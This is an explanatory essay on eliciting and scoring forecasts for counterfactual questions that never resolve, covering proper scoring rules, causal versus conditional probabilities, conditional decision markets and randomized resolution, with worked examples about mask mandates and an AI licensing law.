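# Eliciting and scoring forecasts on counterfactual questions that will never resolve

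## What is a question that never resolves, and why can it not be scored in the ordinary way?

In judgmental forecasting, people assign probabilities to uncertain events and later check them against what happened. Forecasting tournaments rank people by the accuracy of their probabilities. Prediction markets reward them with money, by letting them trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Both depend on someone eventually looking up the answer, which isn't possible for some questions. A forecasting question is unresolvable if its answer will never be known, or will be known too late to reward or correct the forecasters. Many unresolvable questions are counterfactual, meaning they are about what would happen, or would have happened, under a condition that does not hold. Policy decisions routinely depend on such questions, so researchers have looked for substitutes for the missing answer,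 such as paying forecasters to predict one another's forecasts or testing them in simulated worlds where history can be run twice.

Suppose a developer trains a language model, adds safeguards (training to refuse dangerous requests, plus filters on the output) and releases it. A year later, no user has done serious harm with it. A regulator deciding whether to make such safeguards compulsory wants to know whether somebody with no scientific training would have used the same model to build a weapon otherwise out of reach if the developer had released it without safeguards. One analyst puts the probability at 5% and another at 60%. Because the developer released the model with safeguards that year, no later event will settle which analyst was closer.

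### What a score does

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

The squaring is there for a reason. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *r*, the expected loss is

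*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero exactly when *r* = *p*, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a loss of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.25 from saying 90%. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the loss were the plain distance between report and outcome, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, and so would do best to exaggerate.

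If the question never resolves, the organizer has no outcome to put into the scoring formula. Whether the organizer then pays a flat fee or voids the question, every forecast earns the same, including one made without thought. A small chance of resolution preserves the incentive to be honest but weakens it. If a question has a 5% chance of resolving, and that chance doesn't depend on the answer, honesty is still optimal, but the expected penalty for reporting 90% instead of an honest 70% drops from 0.04 to 0.002. A sponsor could make up for this by multiplying the prize by twenty, but no multiplier helps if the chance of resolution is zero.

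Accountability in forecasting consists of a reason to work and be honest, a way to identify skilled forecasters, and feedback they can learn from, and an unresolvable question provides none of these. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* that without objective answers, organizers lose both their best measure for identifying skilled forecasters and their means of motivating analytic effort. An experiment in the same paper suggests that this motivation matters, since people who knew that nobody would score them forecast less accurately than people competing for a prize on Brier scores. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) treat rapid feedback on accuracy as a prerequisite for learning.

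When no outcome can settle a question, people often answer it according to their political convictions. In the early 1990s the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives mostly thought so and liberals mostly did not, and the answers tracked ideology so closely that the question could have served as an item on an ideology scale. Both groups agreed on how easily the condition could have come true, since everybody accepts that Reagan nearly died in the 1981 shooting, but they disagreed about what would have followed. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, compares this to experiments in which the scientist always gets to invent the data for the control group.

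### Four ways for the answer to go missing

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a program on questions about how history would have differed if a given actor had taken a different action on a given date. Nobody can rerun history to answer such questions, but evidence can still bear on them. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, argues that they differ from ordinary historical claims only in degree. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, the CIA had a team work out which procedures would have caught him earlier, and the team could draw on detailed knowledge of how Ames and the Soviet handlers behaved. Evidence can also overturn a counterfactual. President Kennedy believed that Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had taken a firmer stand earlier. According to Lebow, evidence from the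 Gorbachev era suggested that Khrushchev sent them secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve. Some answers to a past counterfactual are therefore clearly better than others, but weighing archives takes judgment and doesn't produce the 0 or 1 that a Brier score needs.

A conditional question never resolves if its condition fails. "If the government mandates masks by June, how many people will die this year?" is an ordinary question while a mandate is still possible, but the organizer voids it if June passes without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes the same shift in everyday language: "if the coin lands heads, you will win" becomes "if it had landed heads, you would have won" once the coin has landed tails. Forecasters can still earn a proper score when the condition comes true. Conditional markets rely on this, and cancel all bets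 if the condition fails.

A question about the effect of an action, such as "How many lives would a mask mandate save?", compares two worlds, and at most one of them will exist. Even if the government imposes the mandate, the question never resolves, because nobody can observe the death toll without it.

**Outcomes that come too late or leave no one to score them.** Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock worry that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve, by which time the chance to act has gone. Delay also shrinks the reward. At 5% interest, $100 payable in fifty years is worth less than $9 today. Human extinction is a worse case because the usual scoring rule rewards a false report. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 10%. If humanity survives, reporting 10% gives a Brier loss of 0.01, while reporting 0% gives no loss. If it does not, no one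 is left to collect a reward. The best report is therefore 0%, whatever the forecaster believes. Honest reporting was still the best strategy in the earlier calculation, with its 5% chance of resolution, only because that chance did not depend on the answer.

### What happens given X, and what happens if somebody brings X about

Questions about actions have a further difficulty, which would remain even if they all resolved. The conditional probability P(Y|X) is how likely Y is when X happens on its own. The interventional probability P(Y|do X) is how likely Y is when someone intervenes to make X happen, regardless of what would otherwise have caused it. Someone deciding whether to do X normally needs the interventional probability, but a question of the form "if X happens, will Y happen?" elicits the conditional one.

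Karger and colleagues illustrate the gap with the mask mandate. Mandates may lower mortality, but high mortality also raises support for mandates. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could therefore, quite consistently, predict *more* deaths given a mandate than given none. Some invented numbers show how large the distortion can get:

| | Severe wave | Mild wave |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wave | 50% | 50% |
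| Chance that the government imposes a mandate | 80% | 20% |
| Deaths without a mandate | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 360,000 | 180,000 |

The mandate cuts deaths by a tenth in both severe and mild waves. But governments mostly impose mandates in severe waves, so expected deaths are 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 324,000 given a mandate and 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 240,000 given no mandate. Someone who took the difference as the mandate's effect would conclude that it kills 84,000 people. Expected deaths are actually 270,000 if the government imposes the mandate regardless of the wave and 300,000 if it rules one out regardless of the wave, so the mandate saves 30,000 lives in expectation.

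Researchers who work with causal models (diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, with an equation for each effect) do this step mechanically. To evaluate "if X were so", they delete every arrow into X, set X to the desired value, and recompute everything X affects. In the example, they would delete the arrow from the severity of the wave to the mandate and keep the arrow from the mandate to deaths.

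The distortion can also make the risk look lower than it is. Developers are presumably most willing to release a model without safeguards when their tests show it is too weak to be dangerous. If so, the probability of harm *given* an unguarded release could be very low, even if removing the safeguards from a randomly chosen strong model would be much more likely to cause harm.

### Writing the condition

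Karger and colleagues propose wording the question so that forecasters estimate the outcome on the assumption that the government implements the policy immediately, "holding all else equal in the immediate short-run". Forecasters can then concentrate on the epidemiology instead of asking what political circumstances would produce a mandate. The word "immediately" also makes the estimate simpler. Someone who has to say in March 2020 what a mandate in March 2021 would do must first imagine every state the pandemic might be in by then, estimate the effect in each, and average the estimates.

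In this design, the estimated effect is the difference between that forecast and an unconditional baseline, which, as the paper notes in a footnote, already includes some chance that the government adopts the policy anyway. In the example above, the baseline is 282,000 deaths because the government imposes a mandate half the time. Comparing it with 270,000 gives an effect of 12,000 lives, less than half of the true 30,000. Both figures are defensible. The smaller one is the number of lives saved by acting now rather than doing whatever the government would otherwise have done, and the larger one compares a mandate with no mandate. For the second comparison, Karger and colleagues suggest a third forecast that assumes no immediate implementation. That wording still allows a mandate later in the year, so a question writer who wants the full 30,000 would have to exclude one for the whole period.

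"All else equal" also doesn't specify which facts to hold fixed. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked in 1947 which facts we keep when we say that a match would have lit if someone had struck it. We keep the oxygen and the dryness of the match. We can't keep every actual fact, since one of them is that the match did not light. Nor can we keep whatever would still have been true if someone had struck the match, because that is itself the kind of claim we are trying to explain. Context usually determines which other facts we keep, and the choice varies between contexts. In Quine's example, Caesar in command during the Korean War would have used the atom bomb if we keep his ruthlessness fixed, but catapults if we keep his knowledge of weapons fixed.

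The answer can also depend on how the counterfactual condition comes about. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, considers what the author would have had for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. The answer is bread if the children had eaten all the oatmeal, but if nobody had been to the shop, there would have been no bread either. Lebow thinks such connections defeat most attempts to change one thing and leave the rest alone. Richard Nixon, for example, was more hawkish than Kennedy. If he had won the 1960 election, the same hawkishness that would have inclined him to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba might have led him to send American troops into the failing Bay of Pigs invasion a year earlier. There might then have been no communist Cuba for Khrushchev to arm.

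Virmajoki replies that people confuse "what would have happened if X had been different?" with "what would have happened in the most likely circumstances in which X was different?". This is the distinction between P(Y|do X) and P(Y|X) again. For questions about isolated policies, the reply seems right to me about the *causes* of the condition, since the question writer can stipulate that somebody removes the oatmeal. It doesn't settle the Nixon case, where the trouble comes from the *consequences* of the condition, because the writer has to decide which consequences may unfold and which stay fixed. Virmajoki accepts either choice as long as the question states it clearly.

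A usable version of the AI question might specify that on March 1 the developer offers the model through its usual paid service, with the refusal training undone and the filters off, and says so publicly. The model's other abilities, its price and all competing products are as they actually were on that date. From then on everyone reacts as they would to such a release, and the government may order the model's withdrawal. What is the probability that within twelve months a person without scientific training uses the model to build a weapon of a specified type, and could not have done so with other available tools? A regulator interested in the model itself, rather than in how fast the authorities would respond, would add that no withdrawal takes place. The probabilities for the two versions could easily be very different.

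The twelve-month limit exists because errors compound. Lebow imagines a chain in which Mozart lives to 65, founds a new artistic style and thereby indirectly prevents both world wars. With five steps at 50% each, the chain has a probability of about 3%. The political scientist James Fearon would allow only counterfactuals whose condition is close to its effect in time and, in some sense, in space. Lebow considers this far too restrictive for historians, who would lose many of their most interesting questions, but a tournament organizer can be stricter.

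### Whether there is an answer to be right about

Even a carefully worded counterfactual question may have no true answer, observable or not. On the standard philosophical account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. The two disagreed about cases where different outcomes hold in worlds equally similar to ours. For example, if the composers Bizet (French) and Verdi (Italian) had been compatriots, both might have been Italian or both French. Lewis held that neither "both would have been Italian" nor "both would have been French" is true, while Stalnaker held that one of them must be, though it is indeterminate which.

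The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* uses a case in Stalnaker's favor that also matters to forecasters. Suppose nobody ever flips a certain fair coin. Most people say there is a 50% chance that it would have landed heads if someone had. But if "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false, as Lewis's view suggests, then each should get 0%. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, is much more skeptical. He argues that because physics gives the air in an office a minute chance of tunneling out through the walls, it isn't strictly true that you would breathe normally if you were in there, and that most everyday counterfactuals are false for the same kind of reason. *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* disputes that such statements have objective truth values, and notes that Lewis and Stalnaker themselves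 admit that such statements are often indeterminate.

I don't think forecasters need to wait for the philosophers here.

A question can ask for the chance that the outcome would have had, and 50% is a good answer for the unflipped coin on either view. An all-knowing judge would then return a number *x* between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and a squared penalty (*r* − *x*)² on the forecaster's report *r* would still reward reporting an honest expectation of *x*. The condition can still be vague, however. If "without safeguards" could mean either missing filters or freely downloadable weights, there may be a different chance for each reading, and two analysts who say 5% and 60% may not disagree, because each may have a different reading in mind.

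A question about the past must also specify whether forecasters should hold fixed how later chance events turned out (which variants of a virus emerged, for example) or use the chances as they stood when the condition would have taken effect. The two approaches can give different answers. If you decline to bet on heads and the coin then comes up heads, most people accept that you would have won if you had bet, although the chance beforehand was only 50%.

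In 1996, Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for counterfactual arguments. An argument should clearly identify its cause and effect, and the principles that connect them should be consistent with one another and with the imagined condition. It should change as little history as possible. Its connecting principles should fit well-established theory and statistics, and they should have implications that can be checked elsewhere in the real world.

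These tests can discredit a bad argument, but they can't replace an outcome. Some may also reject good questions. Virmajoki gives the example of a bacterial culture that doubles every hour and has reached 4,000 cells. Given its growth rate, it could not have had 8,000 at that point, yet anyone can work out that 8,000 would have become 16,000 an hour later. Lebow's complaint is more damaging for policy questions. International politics has hardly any well-established theory for a counterfactual to be consistent with, and what people treat as a base rate is often ideological conviction, the same problem the Reagan question had. The demand for checkable implications holds up best, because it tests the principle behind the counterfactual rather than the counterfactual itself. Nobody can observe the year in which the developer left the safeguards off, but researchers can observe whether novices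 get further on a harmless laboratory task with an unguarded model than without one.

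## Do conditional prediction markets show what an action would cause?

A conditional prediction market works like an ordinary one, except that it refunds all bets if a stated condition isn't met. Suppose a legislature is debating a law that would require developers to get a license before training the most capable AI systems. An organizer opens two markets on whether a serious AI incident will happen within three years. Bets in the first count only if the law passes, and bets in the second count only if it fails. Someone who buys a contract in the first market for 20 cents gets the 20 cents back if the law fails. If the law passes, the contract pays $1 if an incident follows and nothing otherwise.

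If X is the law passing, Y is the incident and *q* is the price, the expected profit from buying one contract is P(X) × (P(Y|X) − *q*), which is zero when *q* = P(Y|X). Traders who buy below that price and sell above it therefore push the price toward the conditional probability. The chance that the law passes affects how much they can expect to make, but not the price at which their expected profit is zero.

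The economist Robin Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, builds a conditional market from simple tickets. One ticket pays $1 if the United States moves troops, and another pays $1 if it moves troops and there is a war. If traders swap one of the second kind for 0.3 of the first, they are estimating a 30% probability of war given a troop movement.

*Prediction market does not imply causation*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, examines a conditional market that used internet points instead of money. Its price implied an 18% chance that a nuclear weapon would be launched in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and related markets implied a 5.4% chance if it did not. The same two prices could have arisen because traders expected NATO and Russian planes to clash, or because they thought that only unusually aggressive leaders would declare a no-fly zone and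 that such leaders would take other risks as well.

### The licensing law in numbers

Suppose the danger from AI has a 30% chance of being high and a 70% chance of being low. Traders know only these odds. Legislators will learn more before they vote, perhaps from classified tests, and will pass the law with 80% probability if the danger is high and 10% if it is low. The law lowers the chance of an incident from 50% to 30% when the danger is high, and from 5% to 3% when it is low.

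| Danger | Law | Share of cases | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Passes | 24% | 30% |
| High | Fails | 6% | 50% |
| Low | Passes | 7% | 3% |
| Low | Fails | 63% | 5% |

The law passes in 31% of cases, and the danger is high in most of those cases. The price in the first market is therefore (0.24 × 0.30 + 0.07 × 0.03) / 0.31 = 23.9%. The price in the second is (0.06 × 0.50 + 0.63 × 0.05) / 0.69 = 8.9%. Someone who treated the difference between the prices as the law's effect would conclude that licensing adds 15 percentage points of risk.

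If the legislature passed the law regardless of the danger, the risk would be 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 11.1%. If it never passed the law, the risk would be 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 18.5%. The law therefore lowers the risk by 7.4 percentage points.

The traders haven't made a mistake. Someone who correctly believed that imposing the law would bring the risk to 11.1%, and therefore sold contracts in the first market at 15 cents, would lose about 9 cents on average for every contract that counted. The mask mandate in the previous section had the same causal structure, but forecasters there merely answered a different question from the policymaker's, whereas traders in this market lose money if they answer the policymaker's question.

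Some repairs borrowed from statistics are easy to apply but only partly solve the problem. One is to condition on something that happens soon and bet on something that happens later, such as a company's stock price in two years if it fires its CEO next month. A later fall in the stock price then can't have caused the firing. But dynomight points out that a hidden common cause can remain. If a spiteful new owner might both fire the CEO and wreck the company, the firing is evidence that the stock will fall, even if the CEO is terrible.

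Another fix is to run a separate pair of markets for each level of danger. The prices would then be 30% with the law and 50% without it when the danger is high, and 3% and 5% when it is low, so the law would appear to reduce the risk in both cases. This requires someone to measure the danger well enough to settle bets on it. The organizer also has to separate the markets by every other shared cause of the law and the incident, but not by anything the law changes.

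Hanson has suggested an election market in which bets count only if the vote is nearly tied, so that luck more or less picks the winner. Similarly, bets on the licensing law could count only if it passed or failed by a vote or two. Close votes may have effects of their own, though, for example if the losing side disputes the result.

### Hanson, dynomight and the trick coin

A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each option, whose prices somebody uses to choose an option. In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson dates the proposal to April 25, 1996. The proposal combines bets that depend on a decision with the old observation that speculative markets pool scattered information well. Hanson calls government run this way "futarchy".

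The objection from confounding dates back to at least 2015, when the post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* described a society that governs itself by conditional prediction markets and picks the wrong president because the markets are confounded. Later posts by dynomight argued that conditional prices deserve the same caution as observational studies in medicine and social science.

Bolton Bailey turned one of dynomight's thought experiments into a real market, and Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* discusses it at length. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, with a 59% chance that the result is heads. The organizer reveals coin B's result 24 hours before trading ends, then flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancels the market on the other coin. Before the reveal, coin A is one percentage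 point more likely to land heads, but traders bid coin B far above coin A.

Traders were right to pay a high price for the contract on coin B. If coin B turned out to be the always-heads coin, its price would rise to $1, the organizer would flip it, and the contract would pay $1. If it turned out to be the always-tails coin, its price would collapse, the organizer would flip the other coin, and holders would get their money back. So the contract was worth buying at any price below $1. After the reveal, the prices matched the true chances and the final choice of coin was sound, but anyone who had acted on the earlier prices would have chosen the worse coin.

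Hanson's analysis allows for a small probability α that the organizer flips the lower-priced coin. A buyer of coin B at the early stage then breaks even at a price of

0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α).

This is $1 when α is zero and about 96 cents when α is 5%. It drops to the unbiased 59 cents only when α is 50%, which means the organizer ignores the prices and picks a coin at random.

In a second version, which nobody seems to have run with real traders, the bias lasts until the decision. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the organizer closes the market and flips a coin, and the same chance that the organizer reveals coin B, so either is equally likely to happen first. If traders expect the organizer to pick coin B whenever closing comes first, they break even on coin B at about 74 cents. This is well above 60 cents, so the organizer does pick coin B, which is the wrong choice.

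Hanson accepts both results and attributes them to a sequence in which traders set prices, new information arrives, and then somebody decides. The licensing example also follows this sequence, since the classified tests come between the prices and the vote. To avoid it, people with access to the decision maker's information should be allowed to trade, and the decision maker should announce the decision shortly before making it, so that traders needn't fear it will be based on information they lack. If the timing is uncertain, a market can be held just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. For the licensing law, legislators who had seen the tests would trade, and prices would settle at 30% and 50% or at 3% and 5%, either of which would make licensing look like an improvement.

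### When the prices themselves decide

The same reasoning suggests that a stronger fix is to take the decision away from people who know more than the market. *Decision Selection Bias*, another of Hanson's posts, argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. Suppose the law passes automatically if the first market's price is below the second's, and traders still know only that there is a 30% chance of high danger. They then learn nothing about the danger from the law passing. They price the contracts at 11.1% and 18.5%, so the law passes, as it should.

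In the post, Hanson also argues that serious distortions are rare even if someone else decides. In his main example, a board knows exactly what the company would be worth with and without its CEO, while speculators know only that the two values lie within an oval region. Hanson chose the oval so that the conditional prices would favor keeping a CEO whom the company should dismiss. With most other ovals, the prices favor the right decision.

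Critics of futarchy respond that traders can reintroduce confounding by themselves. If the price determines the decision, the decision still reveals something about what other traders know, because the price depends on their knowledge. Suppose many traders each have a vague private impression of the danger, and all believe a licensing law would win only if the danger was high. If they put the chance of high danger, given that the law passes, above 57%, the price in the first market exceeds 18.5% and the law fails. Their bets in that market are then cancelled, so nobody loses money on the belief or finds out whether it was true. Confounding can also favor a bad policy, such as an extravagant public monument that wins approval because traders associate such spending with a strong economy.

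The critics call this arrangement parasitic because traders use the policy markets to bet on the state of the world, while everyone else bears the policy's consequences. They also argue that the distortion is worst when private impressions are noisy and widely scattered, which is when combining them in a market would be most useful.

How much this matters depends on whether traders could make money by breaking the pattern. If prices fully reveal what everyone knows before the decision, the pattern disappears, because licensing lowers the risk at either level of danger. One rich trader could also break it by selling contracts in the first market until the price fell below 18.5%. The law would then pass for a reason unrelated to the danger, and each contract sold above 18.5 cents would be worth 11.1 cents. A small trader can't do this, because the law passes only if many others have sold too,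 and they may know something. The critics' formal model assumes the correlation between approval and good times instead of deriving it from the traders' information, so it doesn't resolve the issue. The argument therefore shows that confounding can occur even when prices decide the policy, but not that harmful policies would usually win.

### Lying in the market that will be cancelled

Decision markets have another problem that arises even without confounding. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever the market rates as more likely to be profitable. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees with the wind forecast but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance. The market pays experts for improving on the previous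 forecast.

If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert is paid nothing because the solar market is void and the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert instead corrects the solar forecast to 1/3 and falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The false claim is then never scored, and the expert expects to gain 2/9 under the example's quadratic scoring rule. The expert has no stake in the company and no preference between energy sources, so the cancellation clause alone makes it profitable to steer the company into the worse investment.

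Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalized this problem in 2010. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using market-like mechanisms for real decisions as hard in general.

### Letting chance decide

In theory, randomization solves both problems if the organizer does it correctly. It barely helps if the legislature holds its usual vote 95% of the time and flips a coin the other 5%, and bets on the chosen option count either way. The prices in the licensing example move only from 23.9% and 8.9% to 22.9% and 9.3%, because most decisions still come from ordinary votes.

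Dynomight describes a better version that uses a 20-sided die. If it comes up 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision maker does whatever seems best, which can include following the prices. If it comes up 20, a coin flip decides and the bets count. Because the bets count only when a coin decides, traders can treat whether the law passes as independent of the danger, and the prices should be 11.1% and 18.5%.

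Randomly adopting policies could be expensive, so *Decision Selection Bias* proposes that the organizer instead randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. Hanson expects this to give good estimates of what would happen without adoption. In the licensing example, it works only if the "no law" bets count solely after a random rejection. If they also count after ordinary rejections, the price rises only from 8.9% to 9.6%. If they count only after random rejections, the price is 39.8%, because the legislature wanted the law in all of those cases. Comparing 39.8% with the 23.9% in the other market correctly shows the effect of licensing in the circumstances where the legislature would choose it.

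The organizer can let every decision count, instead of throwing away most of the bets, and pay more for the unlikely ones. If the organizer takes option *a* with probability *d*, it divides the score on *a* by *d*. A score of 0.8 on an option with a 1% chance pays 80 if that option is taken, so its expected value is 0.01 × 80 = 0.8, the same as if the organizer had been certain to take it. Because *d* cancels for every option, an expert has the same expected payment as in a set of ordinary prediction markets, one for each option, that all resolve. In the energy example, the expert no longer gains by steering the company toward solar.

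This can't work if *d* is zero, and Chen and colleagues prove that no other payment rule can work either. Suppose some set of final forecasts leaves solar with no chance of being chosen. Take two experts who agree about wind but disagree about solar. Nobody will check their solar forecasts, so any given report earns both experts the same expected payment. The best report for one is then also best for the other, but their honest reports differ, so no payment rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy for both. Every option therefore needs some chance of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are. Othman and Sandholm had already shown this for decision rules that always pick the best-looking option.

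The theorem applies only to experts who want to maximize the expected payment for their current forecast. Someone who trades several times may still mislead the others early on and profit by correcting them later, as in ordinary prediction markets. The organizer must also know *d*, which in practice means controlling the die. Dividing payments by 0.8 when the danger is high and by 0.1 when it is low would repair the licensing market, but an organizer who knows only that such laws pass 31% of the time would divide every payment by the same number, which would not correct the problem.

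### What the randomness costs

The payments become very uneven. An expert who is owed 80 with probability 1% has an expected payment of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 8. Experts can also owe money, since one who makes a forecast worse by 0.8 would owe 80. Wang notes in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* that such two-sided liabilities are hard to track, and proposes tradable securities as a more convenient form.

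The smallest probability an organizer can give any option is roughly the largest unscaled payment divided by the budget. If the market could owe experts $1,000 before scaling and the organizer has $50,000, each option needs at least a 2% chance of being chosen. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the worst-case loss grows without limit as any option's probability approaches zero.

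Randomizing also means that the organizer sometimes has to choose the worse action on purpose. The expected harm can be small. If a licensing law removes 7.4 points of risk, a 1% chance of dropping it adds 0.074 points on average. But if that 1% chance comes up, the legislature has to drop a law that it now has good reason to think would save lives. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to risk hiring the slower of two developers, and call this "simply not credible behavior". If traders don't believe that the organizer will follow through, the incentive disappears. For some decisions, randomizing would be indefensible even if it were credible. dynomight recommends the 20-sided die but hopes that NATO won't use one to decide on a no-fly zone.

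A decision maker who only wants a good decision can avoid the die. The company can offer one expert a share of the profits and ask which investment to make. The expert then wants what the company wants, so the company can follow the advice every time. Chen and colleagues show that this works for any decision maker who maximizes expected value. But it works with only one expert, and that expert has no reason to say truthfully how the rejected option would have gone, so it doesn't help a sponsor who wants an estimate of the counterfactual.

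### Auditing a random few

The same arithmetic is useful when answers are available but take a lot of time or money to get. Chen and colleagues compare their mechanism to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students who know which question it will be neglect the others. The assistant can instead pick at random, giving every question some chance of being graded, and divide the score on the chosen question by its chance of being picked. Each student's expected grade is then the same as if the assistant had graded the whole exam.

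A research funder could choose at random which experiments to run. In dynomight's version, the funder collects proposals for a hundred large randomized trials and opens a market on the result of each. It then picks 5% of them at random, runs them as written and pays the traders who were right. Traders on the other 95 get their money back, and the funder can use those markets' prices to decide which further trials to fund. If each trial costs $10 million, the funder gets incentivized forecasts of a hundred results for $50 million instead of $1 billion.

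Since each trial has only a 5% chance of being run, the funder should multiply the stakes by twenty to keep the incentive as strong as if every trial were run. The funder also has to choose the trials at random. If it picked those that looked most promising, traders would again be betting on results in the cases where somebody had reason for optimism.

Audits can cover a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions only if forecasters can't tell which are which. If forecasters can see that no trial could settle a question, such as the long-run effect of a world government, they know its audit probability is zero and can neglect it without hurting their scores.

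### What traders did in the laboratory

In theory, people can profit by lying in a decision market. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested whether they do. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, an online labor platform, and excluded nearly half beforehand for failing a test on the rules. There were two urns of 100 balls, each with either 32 or 68 black balls. Participants knew the contents of both urns, but the computerized decision maker did not. Its goal was to draw a black ball, and it chose an urn using the prices in two markets, one for each urn. Only the market on the chosen urn paid out.

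In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone against an automated market maker. In some rounds, the starting prices made misleading the decision maker on average five times as profitable as trading honestly. In those rounds, when the decision maker always picked the higher-priced urn, the combined pricing error in the two markets was about 6 points larger than in a comparison group where both urns paid out, which had an error of about 33 points. There was no such difference in rounds where misleading the decision maker wasn't profitable. So some people did manipulate prices, but the effect on decisions was small. Across all rounds, the worse urn had the higher price 21.8% of the time, compared with 17.4% in the comparison group.

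A second experiment put traders in pairs and found almost no difference: the estimated effect was −0.6 points. With a standard error of 5, though, the effect could still be as large as the one among single traders. The result is therefore too imprecise to support the researchers' conclusion that a second trader eliminates manipulation because a liar can no longer be sure of making the last trade.

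Teschner and colleagues also tested a decision maker who favored the higher-priced urn but sometimes picked the other. This did not reduce manipulation, and the worse urn was chosen 40.2% of the time, compared with 21.8% under the fixed rule. They take this as evidence against randomizing. It is good evidence against that much randomness, but the theory requires only a small chance of choosing each option, with payments scaled to match. Participants also didn't know how likely a manipulated market was to count, so they could hardly weigh that risk against the profit.

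*An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets* (ElKashef, 2023) reports results more favorable to the theory. Participants in these laboratory markets held different private signals about the urns, which the markets could combine. Final prices depended mostly on the signals, as they should, and the incentives created by the decision rule affected how well the markets pooled the information. ElKashef found only two earlier experimental studies of decision markets, one of them by Teschner and colleagues, so the experimental evidence is limited.

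Neither experiment bears much on the confounding dispute. Teschner's participants knew exactly what was in the urns, so they had nothing to infer from the decision maker's choice.

### Money tied up in bets that won't count

A conditional market on an unlikely condition attracts few traders. Suppose the vote on licensing is a year away and contracts in the first market sell for 8 cents, but a trader knows that the causal value is 11.1 cents. Under dynomight's die, these contracts count only if the die comes up 20 and the coin then picks the law, which has a 2.5% chance. The expected profit is 0.025 × 3.1 cents, or about 0.08 cents per contract. The same 8 cents would earn 0.4 cents in a year at 5% interest, so the trader would do better to leave the money in the bank, and the price stays wrong. Correcting it would be worthwhile only if the contracts had at least a 13% chance of counting.

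Scaled payments don't solve this if traders must deposit their possible losses in advance. Multiplying the payment by 40 raises the expected profit to 3.1 cents, but it also raises the deposit to $3.20 and the lost interest to 16 cents. Letting traders skip the deposit would avoid the lost interest, but then traders who lost could refuse to pay.

One proposal is to let traders use lottery tickets as the deposit. A ticket that pays $3.20 only if the die and the coin activate the bet should cost about 8 cents, so the trader ties up 8 cents and still has $3.20 when it is needed. Somebody can sell such tickets safely because the chance of paying out is a known 2.5% and the buyer can't influence it. As far as I can tell, nobody has tried this yet.

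Bets that rarely count also make manipulation cheaper for people with a stake in the decision. For example, a developer who stands to lose $10 million from licensing might buy contracts in the first market to make the law look dangerous. If legislators heed the prices in ordinary votes but the bets count only 2.5% of the time, the developer can risk $10 million in the market at an expected cost of no more than $250,000. The traders who should correct the price face the interest problem just described. Evidence on manipulators with outside interests is mixed. Teschner and colleagues cite one experiment in which manipulators failed to distort prices and another in which they succeeded and fooled observers.

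### Why the past stays out of reach

All of these designs rely on a condition that might still come true. Once the legislature has rejected the law, the chance that it passed is zero. A market on what would have happened if it had passed would cancel every bet, so traders could quote 1% or 99% at no risk. Scaling can't help because it would mean dividing by zero, and last year's vote can no longer be decided at random.

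An organizer who opened the market before the vote can still look up the last price for the option the legislature didn't take. If the decision was made by rolling a die, traders had a reason to make that price match what they expected from the option. But the price reflects only what they knew at the time. If researchers later discover how dangerous that year's systems were, nobody can earn anything by updating the price.

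Randomizing many similar decisions gives a better check. If fifty states each flipped a coin to decide whether to pass a licensing law, researchers could compare incident rates in states with and without the law to see how well traders had predicted its average effect. They still would not know whether a particular state that had an incident without the law would have avoided it with the law.

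## Can forecasters be scored on how well they predict each other?

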